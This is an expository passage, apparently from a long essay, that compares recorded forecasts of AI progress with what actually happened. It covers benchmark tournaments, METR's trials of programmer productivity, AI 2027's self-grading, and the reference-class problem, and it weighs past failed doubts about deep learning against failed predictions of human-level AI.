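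Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI covers work that people do mostly at a computer, so even a delay of decades in robotics would do little to refute him. The optimist in the online exchange similarly argued that software and AI engineering are the abilities that matter most for further progress. Brooks's correct predictions are much stronger evidence against forecasts that AI will soon take over driving, nursing and factory work. In January 2025 he also wrote that AI was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists, which bears more directly on Aschenbrenner's forecast, but he gave no dates for those doubts.

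## Forecasts recorded before the outcome was known

Other researchers have put the same questions to groups of people, kept every answer, and compared them all with what happened, rather than relying on one forecaster like Brooks. If an organizer asks 100 people in January what the best score on a test will be in December, the organizer can check all 100 answers at the end of the year and count them equally, whether or not anyone would have remembered or quoted them. By contrast, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who built an older database of AI predictions, had to work with whatever people had happened to publish.

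The choice of questions still introduces some bias. Organizers tend to ask about benchmarks that models currently fail but might soon pass, where a surprise is likely to mean fast progress. A record score also can't fall. In 2021 the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and one group of forecasters expected 12.7% a year later. Their forecast could have been at most about 6 points too high, but as much as 87 points too low. The average error can therefore make even good forecasters look pessimistic. A fairer measure is how often the result beats their median forecast, the value they think is as likely to be too high as too low. For good forecasters, that should happen about half the time.

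### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, paid that group of forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict record scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four summers. The benchmarks included MATH and MMLU, which is a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Steinhardt compared the first forecasts with the results in *AI forecasting, one year in*. The record on MATH had reached 50.3%, and the forecasters had not expected it to pass 50% until 2025. The record on MMLU was about 68%, compared with a forecast of 57%. The group had thought both results very unlikely.

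The forecasters may have been less certain than their recorded forecasts suggest. One participant commented on Steinhardt's post that Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty people could express. The participant estimated a 40% chance that, without that limit, their forecast would have covered the MMLU result, but only about a 10% chance for MATH.

Some forecasters did better in the next round. By the summer of 2023, the records were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt, who in 2021 had expected even slower progress than his forecasters, had recorded new forecasts in July 2022. He guessed a little too high on MATH and too low on MMLU, and neither result surprised him much. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU, with a July 2022 median of 72.5%.

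People who retell these results tend to make them sound more one-sided. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents them as part of a decade in which AI kept surprising experts, and repeats Steinhardt's early view that experts had underestimated progress even more than the generalist forecasters had. But he based that view on his own guesses and informal conversations, because hardly any researchers had recorded forecasts in 2021. Researchers who recorded forecasts in 2022 did better than the generalists. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) does mention this improvement, and recommends regular tournaments on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months.

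AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asked them in mid-2022 when AI would reach various milestones. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, they thought it would take years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer easily googled questions better than an expert. ChatGPT came out a few months later and could write a passable essay, so the essay forecast was too slow. The forecast about answering questions is harder to judge, since the first ChatGPT often made up facts.

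Open Philanthropy published an analysis of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that offered prize money. The analysis also found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that the community expected more progress than occurred. Such results probably depend a good deal on the choice of questions.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

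The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the 169 participants as domain experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities that each group had given to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

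| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The record score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The record score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The record score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If a forecaster's 2.3% probabilities are accurate, events given that probability should happen about once in 43 tries. So the superforecasters predicted the Olympiad result badly, and the experts did only somewhat better.

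These four mistakes are not independent, though, because faster-than-expected progress in language models raised all four results. The Olympiad question also has the same problem as "never" claims. Participants had to name the year of the first gold medal, so by 2025 only an early success could settle it. The MATH and MMLU questions are better evidence because they had a fixed date.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were closer for AI but further off for climate technology. Their better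 results on AI may come as much from enthusiasm for their own subject as from insight. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend rule. The questions somewhat favored the simple rules, since many concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Still, the results make it harder to settle arguments about AI by comparing forecasters' records. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100.

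### The forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had seen several years of such surprises. The website AI Digest invited them to forecast 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the survey's organizers, compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
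| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
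| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These benchmark forecasts were good. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, though two of them only slightly, and the SWE-bench result was below it. The forecasters had some luck with timing, because while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3 results that raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. About two-thirds of the participants on the leaderboard answered after that.

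All of these questions had the same deadline, so the results could show slow progress as easily as fast progress. But the participants were not typical. AI Digest recruited them mostly through X and its own newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Even this group underestimated revenue growth by almost half. The error was partly due to the survey's starting figure, which used an old number for OpenAI. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so even with the correct figure they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. But the group overestimated public concern, expecting about three times as much as polls later showed.

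Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th. If someone had named those two beforehand, the chance of both finishing in the top 14 by luck would have been about 1 in 1,000. But Epoch AI named them after the ranking was known and didn't report how other well-known forecasters did, so luck was more likely to produce a result like this than that figure suggests. It is still reasonable evidence that some people are better at these forecasts than others.

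Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the next year about as well as those who expected it later, who did slightly better if anything. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the scenario *AI 2027*, calls it naive to conclude that the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030 because the group was about right on benchmarks and its median date was 2030. The same reasoning would support the later dates that other participants gave. Some of them expect benchmark scores to rise just as fast but think those scores have less to do with replacing human workers.

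### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The panel is to run for three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

Some of the panel's forecasts soon looked too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, the level the median expert had predicted for the end of 2030. But a reader pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already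 solved three between them.

In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert said 3.4 hours. At the time, the best model managed about 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

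The panel's first visible mistakes were bound to be mostly underestimates, because a forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too low as soon as a model passes it, but can't be shown to be too high until 2030. The panel can't be scored fairly until the deadlines pass, including those for questions on which progress has been slow and which have drawn little attention.

The wording of questions can also mislead. The panel asked people what share of its members would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. This is a forecast of opinions, so someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" doesn't necessarily think rapid progress has a 30% chance. The institute corrected its report after readers complained about how it had presented the answers. Some readers also objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI.

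### When AI slowed programmers down

Nearly everyone who made a forecast overestimated how much AI would help in a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their own open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, lasting about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task, with equal probability.

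The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economics experts predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. But tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The tasks were fixed before the coin flip, so the programmers couldn't make AI look good by giving it the easy ones or by counting extra lines of code as extra work. But the estimate is rough, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. It also comes from people who knew their code extremely well, working on large projects with high standards and using tools that are now out of date. Fewer than half had used the main tool, the code editor Cursor, before. Becker and colleagues cautioned that the result might not apply elsewhere or to later models.

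METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning group took 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less, though neither result clearly differs from zero. METR (2026) explained that the trial had a selection effect. Many programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially when the pay had dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20 by hand.

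So the second trial probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup was larger than the one it measured, though how much larger is unknown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated speedups of between 5% and 25% under different assumptions about the missing tasks and programmers. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and from this Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. That assumes a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

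Surveys of programmers can't replace the missing evidence. In the first trial, people who had just spent weeks working with AI were wrong even about whether it had sped them up or slowed them down. Forecasters in early 2025 may therefore have been too optimistic about productivity, and those who learned from the trial may then have become too pessimistic.

### Scoring the people who expect AGI soon

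*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, is a detailed story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. They included many checkable numbers and graded their own predictions in February 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story.

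The accuracy of the details varied a lot. The story predicted that the record on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but the company reached a $500 billion valuation several months later than predicted. AI sped up AI research much less than predicted. The authors later said, in an AI Futures Project reply to a reader, that they had concluded from METR's first trial that their starting estimate was too high. By late 2025 they thought the speedup was about what they had originally estimated for the start of the year.

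The overall figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 separate predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and weighting every prediction equally raises the mean to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. But its calculation dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so it's not clear how much of the improvement was real. The forecasters called public interest in AI their biggest error, at least on the survey they had chosen to measure it. They also acknowledged that China had not centralized its AI projects, which the story had predicted would happen by then.

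Even 65% would be remarkable for a story that many people took for science fiction, but the story still predicted faster progress than occurred. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), its authors pushed back their forecasts for superhuman programming over the course of 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland brought theirs forward again in early 2026.

Aschenbrenner's record is harder to grade because he wrote more loosely. He predicted that by 2025 or 2026 AI would "outpace many college graduates". A reading group that reviewed his essay a year later thought this was clearly true for homework and exams but unclear for anything else. In *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), one of its members wondered whether he should get credit if the jump in ability came on time but was mostly due to reasoning and tools, not larger models. That would mean he got the date right, but it would weaken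 his explanation for it.

*Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) judged three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's main predictions to be on track, one clearly wrong, two open, and two too early to grade. His growth trends for AI's abilities, computing power and spending have held up well. He wrongly expected freely available models to fall far behind, but the best Chinese ones were only some months behind the leaders. He was probably too early in expecting revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, since the highest figure in March was about $60 billion. His prediction of AGI by 2027, the one most readers care about, is still open.

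Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is from 2021 and has had more time to be tested. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the forecast's technical claims held up, including that text predictors would turn into chatbots and then agents. Its claims about politics and culture mostly did not hold up.

The annual State of AI Report is a useful comparison because it has published about ten predictions a year since 2018 and graded all that came due. Of 69, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The forecasters grade their own predictions. They don't attach probabilities, so a 48% success rate could be good or bad depending on how unlikely the events were. They overestimated some developments and underestimated others. For example, they predicted a training run costing over $1 billion too early, and wrongly predicted that investment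 in humanoid robots would fade.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers had underestimated it too. So had Todd, whose 2025 article many readers dismissed as hype. Company leaders were the main exception, and Todd calls them only a little too optimistic. But his rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18, and a forecast that takes three times as long to come true is a bad one to plan around.

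### Too low or too high?

The direction of the errors depends mainly on what people were forecasting:

| Subject | Forecasts compared with results |
| --- | --- |
| Benchmarks | Much too low in 2021 and 2022; close for 2025, and slightly too low on balance |
| Mathematics | Usually too low, sometimes by years; about right on FrontierMath in 2025 |
| Revenue | Too low in the 2025 survey and slightly too low in *AI 2027*; Aschenbrenner was probably too high |
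| Adoption | No clear direction yet |
| Productivity | Too high in early 2025; uncertain since |
| Politics and public concern | Too high, in that people expected more change than came |

Forecasts about adoption have the least evidence. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that AI assistants which operate a computer would struggle to become popular in 2025, while coding agents took off. The State of AI Report did best on its industry predictions, which include adoption, and got seven of ten right. Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports the expert panel's forecast that people will use AI in 18% of working hours by 2030, which cannot be checked for years.

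Complete sets of forecasts show that people underestimated AI progress on benchmarks and mathematics, at least until about 2023, so in those areas the track-record argument doesn't depend on selective memory. But most of those people weren't skeptics in Aschenbrenner's sense. The superforecasters who gave a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad gold in 2025 thought it would probably take longer, and many of them would have agreed that AI would eventually win one.

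Optimists most need to be right about productivity, because automating AI research requires AI that makes researchers much faster, whatever it scores on tests. High revenue doesn't prove that AI tools make people more productive, because companies might pay for tools that don't work, at least for a while. The programmers in METR's first trial would presumably have been happy to pay for Cursor, even though it was slowing them down.

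## Which past cases should count as comparable

People in these records underestimated progress on benchmarks and, in early 2025, overestimated how much AI would help programmers. So anyone who applies the record to a new doubt has to decide which past cases resemble that doubt. Statisticians call the set of comparable cases a reference class. Every doubt belongs to many reference classes, and the base rate of failure depends on the choice of class.

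Insurers face the same difficulty. Suppose a 60-year-old man smokes and runs marathons, and that 60% of men his age live to 80, compared with 40% of those who smoke and 80% of those who run marathons. Nothing about the man determines which figure the insurer should use. The insurer could look for men who both smoke and run marathons, but might have records of only four. If the insurer added enough further details, the group would contain only him.

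Many philosophers treated this as a defect of frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens in a class. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that rival accounts of probability have the same problem, unless they fail to explain why probabilities should guide decisions. He thought half of the problem disappears once we accept that there is no single probability that the man will reach 80. There is one probability given that he smokes and another given that he runs marathons, and the two can differ without contradiction. The practical half remains, because the insurer still has to charge him one premium.

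*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with thousands of customers can see which classes predict deaths well, but someone asking whether AI will ever do one particular thing has no such check.

Sometimes it is easy to tell which past cases are comparable. In an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalled writing a school textbook with colleagues about 50 years earlier. He asked each of them to write down how long it would take to hand in the finished book, and every answer was between one and a half and two and a half years. Then he asked the group's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the expert could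 think of none that had finished in less than seven years. The expert already knew this when writing down an optimistic guess.

Kahneman thought comparable cases were harder to choose for films, since one can compare a new film with the director's earlier ones or with others of its genre. He advised using several comparison groups and thinking further if they give different results.

### Four records for one doubt

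Take the doubt that present AI systems, and larger ones of the same kind, will never learn to run a company. It belongs to at least four classes:

| Class | What happened | What that suggests about the doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubts about deep learning since 2012 | Many failed within a few years, especially doubts about language and mathematics tests | It will fail, perhaps soon |
| Forecasts of human-level AI since the 1950s | All those that had come due by 2012 were too early | If it fails, it will fail later than enthusiasts expect |
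| Doubts about fast-growing technical trends | Wrong about solar power, often premature about computer chips, right about aircraft speed | Little, unless one knows what could stop the growth |
| Claims that something is impossible | Right about perpetual motion, wrong about nuclear power | It is weak unless a law of nature or a proof supports it |

The first two rows can both be true, even though they look opposed, because AI could take 40 years to learn to run companies. But they have different implications for someone deciding what to study or invest in now.

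### Seventy years of dates for human-level AI

The best-known study of the second class is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster had given a range.

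Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 (34%) predicted human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that expert forecasts looked no different from non-expert forecasts or from past failures.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) discovered in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data did not record who was an expert. The column they had used recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of the methods. Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil were on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, attributed the error to a misunderstanding of what the data meant, and pointed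 out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Among people working on AGI, 54% predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, 47% of futurists and 13% of everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse". Across the whole collection, 36% of forecasts fell in that range, so the joke fits about a third of them.

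The comparison with past failures has a different flaw, because it includes only forecasts whose dates have passed. A forecast from 1960 could fail by 2012 only if it named a date before 2012, so the failed forecasts had fairly short horizons. Every forecast with such a date was certain to count as a failure, because human-level AI had not arrived, just as a "never" claim can only be settled by being proved wrong. A record of 15 failures out of 15 is therefore little help in choosing between 2030 and 2090.

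The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Muehlhauser (2016) examined a version with 65 forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Friends who read each other's work can easily make the same mistake, so 18 forecasts from one circle are much weaker evidence than 18 independent ones.

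Some famous entries may not belong in the class. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But as Muehlhauser points out, Simon also expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant human-level AI.

Experts were not always so optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42%, correctly expected them to take more than 50. Muehlhauser also reports that the search behind the collection found only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992. He thinks the hype of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem such as configuring computer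 orders.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which takes money and labour and is fairly predictable, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was solving a famous mathematical problem. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when one will be solved. Armstrong and Sotala complained that forecasts based on the growth of computing power often treated human-level AI as needing only grind, without showing that it needed no new insights.

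### Solar panels, computer chips and aircraft

Doubters have a mixed record on fast-growing technologies. For years the International Energy Agency published scenarios in which the world installed solar panels at a roughly constant rate, while the actual rate kept rising. The agency did not call these scenarios forecasts, because they assumed particular policies, but anyone who relied on them expected far too little solar power. Panels became cheaper to make as manufacturers produced more of them, and the lower prices brought more buyers.

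Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People have announced its end many times, often too early. Whether they were wrong depends partly on which measure is used. Until the mid-2000s, engineers could make smaller transistors run faster without the chip producing more heat per unit of area, which is known as Dennard scaling. Since Dennard scaling broke down, transistor counts have kept growing, but clock speeds have risen little.

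Engineers expected this, and Luu recalls that it was a topic in undergraduate classes while Kurzweil was predicting that computer performance would grow even faster than exponentially. Kurzweil was going by the shape of a curve when the engineers knew what produced it. Luu also found that the futurist Alvin Toffler often declared a trend important and likely to continue just before it stopped.

Aircraft speed rose for decades and then levelled off. The Wright brothers reached an airspeed of about 50 kilometres an hour in 1903. In 1976 an American spy plane, the SR-71, reached about 3,500, which is still the official record for a crewed jet. Airliners now cruise at about the same speed as the first successful jet airliners of the late 1950s. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, fuel is expensive, and many governments restricted supersonic flight over land because of the noise. But doubters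 have been wrong about aircraft too. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer as saying "There will never be a bigger plane built" about a plane that held ten people.

Counting these cases gives no useful base rate, because adding a few more examples of either kind could reverse the result. The cases are more useful as evidence about causes. People who expect AI to follow an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then flattening, need to name something that will limit AI the way drag and fuel costs limited aircraft.

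### Coffee, Rutherford and perpetual motion

In an essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attacked what he called the "coffeepocalypse" argument, which says that because people once feared coffee and nothing terrible happened, AI will be fine too. He answered that other worries came true, and that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which did great harm. He compared the argument to saying that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a fish. According to the blogger algon33, Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI with fears of coffee.

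Alexander then noticed that he had liked an argument of the same form. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about the risks of AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Russell uses the story to argue that we shouldn't be too sure superintelligent AI is impossible, but Rutherford's mistake is one case, like the coffee example.

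Alexander tried two ways of rescuing such arguments. The first was to treat the story as proof that confident people can be wrong. This only refutes someone who is 100% certain, and few people are. It doesn't show that confident people are likely to be wrong, just as one person winning the lottery doesn't show that you are likely to win.

The second was to treat the story as a reminder of many similar cases, which requires showing that they outnumber the opposite ones. Alexander wrote that, for Russell's story, failed claims of impossibility would have to be more common than correct ones, such as the claim that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. He admitted that almost nobody has counted, and that insisting on a count "would eliminate 90%+ of discourse".

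His standard seems too strict for Russell. If even a fifth of experts' confident denials turned out wrong, that would be a good reason not to be 99% sure of the next one. The coffee argument concludes that a fear will not come true, so it works only if nearly all such fears were false alarms. The track-record argument similarly concludes that present doubts will fail, so it works only if nearly all comparable doubts failed.

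The cases are hard to count because people disagree about how they turned out. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did use them to organize the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. algon33 argues that many other supposedly foolish warnings were correct, such as the warning that machines would put textile workers out of work. On this view, the people who gave the warnings were often right about the effect but didn't foresee the benefits that came with it. algon33 offers no data for some of the other examples, such as television ruining people's ability to read complex works, but the textile example is sound, so it is a mistake to count it as a false alarm.

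Claims of impossibility are most reliable when a well-tested law or a proof supports them, as conservation of energy does for the claim that perpetual motion machines are impossible. Critics of AI have looked for similar support. Muehlhauser describes a 1961 book in which the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Muehlhauser replied that human brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so it is unclear why machines couldn't be.

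The same reply applies to the doubt that AI could run a company. People run companies, so no law of nature forbids it. But a neural network trained by present methods might still be unable to learn to do it.

### Which patterns carry over

Even with a complete list of past doubts, we would have to decide which pattern in the list will continue. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to expect that other pieces will, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to expect that the other men are. The two inferences have the same form, but Goodman called only the first regularity projectible, meaning that past cases support predictions about new ones.

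Goodman's most famous example uses an invented word, "grue", for anything that is either green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after 2030 will be blue. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, so something else must justify our preference for "green". Goodman answered that people have long used "green" in predictions and have never used "grue" that way.

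The failed doubts about deep learning fit more than one description. Besides being about deep learning, most were about tasks that have plentiful examples or answers that are easy to check, such as exam questions and games of Go. A doubt that deep learning can run a company fits the first description but mostly not the second. The list alone isn't enough to decide which description to extrapolate from.

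In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists who write about AI hype, divided learning problems into perception, judgement and social prediction, such as forecasting crime or job performance. They thought success at one kind was poor evidence about the others. They noted that Sutton's four examples of the bitter lesson came from chess, Go, vision and language, where it is often clear what counts as a right answer. In car financing, by contrast, one team of data scientists struggled to define what their model should predict.

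They also argued that deep learning now faced obstacles that were partly social. An error in choosing an advertisement does little harm, but one in a hospital or a self-driving car can be catastrophic. They thought researchers who were used to declaring a problem solved once a model did well on a benchmark would underestimate how long the remaining work takes.

Later evidence has weakened their most quotable claim, that predicting the future was "the one thing it's really bad at". They soon added a note calling the paragraph oversimplified. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

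The institute had last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it had to extrapolate to make the comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used Metaculus figures to estimate that the best AI systems would score about 31, compared with 36 for the top human professionals. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found another weakness, which is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters it had tested, 442 did worse than that price, and none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, clearly beat it. The tie on market questions may therefore be partly because both sides stayed close to the price. Still, a system that forecasts about as well as superforecasters is not really bad at forecasting.

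Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claim, that deep learning struggles to predict individual lives and barely improves on simple statistics, has held up better. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, including Kapoor, organized a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years (*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, 2026). They scored entries by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model identifies most of the people who had a child and wrongly flags few others.

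The best model using records of the whole population was a set of decision trees, a long-established method, which scored 0.59. A fine-tuned large language model and another transformer each scored 0.57. With a much smaller but more personal survey, the best score was 0.76, while a simple model that used only people's stated plans for children scored 0.64. Sivak and colleagues also simulated the luck in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that it would limit even an ideal model to between 0.86 and 0.96. That luck accounts for at most about a third of the gap between the best population-records model and a perfect score.

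An earlier result from some of the same researchers was a little more encouraging. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on written summaries of 6 million Dutch lives, and it predicted births better than a simple demographic benchmark. Adding a tree-based model's predictions to the summaries improved its performance, so those predictions evidently contained information the language model hadn't captured on its own.

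Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of how well machine learning predicts people's lives. They used data on American children up to age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, such as household income and whether the child had ever been suspended from school. They trained up to 15,160 models per outcome. Most outcomes were hard to predict, and even for the most predictable ones, this elaborate procedure usually predicted little better than a very simple one. But they had data on only 2,121 families and used standard methods available when they began, so this is weak evidence about the newest systems.

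These results matter less than they might seem to for the doubt that an AI could run a company. Human managers run companies without being able to foresee which employees will have a child or quit, and an AI manager would only have to do as well as they do.

The objection about messy institutions is stronger. AI agents have moved some way beyond tidy tests, as their rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on the freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index* shows. But a freelance client has already decided what to ask for, and much of a manager's work is making that decision. Some barriers also have nothing to do with learning. British law requires every company to have at least one human director, so an AI might be capable of running a company for years before it could legally do so alone.

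### What makes a class worth using

A past case is comparable to a new one if what caused progress in the first also applies to the second. Past predictions that AI would fail at mathematics were wrong because developers trained larger models, had them reason step by step, and could check millions of answers automatically. All of these causes still apply to a harder mathematics test. They apply less well to running a company, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was good, and nobody can repeat the decision a million times.

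A forecaster can get further by splitting the doubt into separate tasks. Keeping accounts, writing software and drafting contracts resemble work at which AI has already improved quickly. Choosing a strategy or winning a bank's trust has fewer close precedents. The forecaster could use a different reference class for each task, and would probably get early dates for some and very uncertain dates for others.

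The class also needs enough cases. If only 37% of doubts fail, three picked at random will still all fail about one time in 20, so three failures in a footnote can't rule that rate out, even if the author picked them fairly. By the same standard, ruling out a rate of 80% takes 14 failures in a row. The cases must also be independent, and four surprises from one improvement in language models are not independent.

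Finally, one should choose the class of comparable cases before looking at the results. Luu tried to do this by grading futurists from Wikipedia's list. But he had to rely on memory to find good forecasters to compare them with, and admitted that this could bias the comparison.

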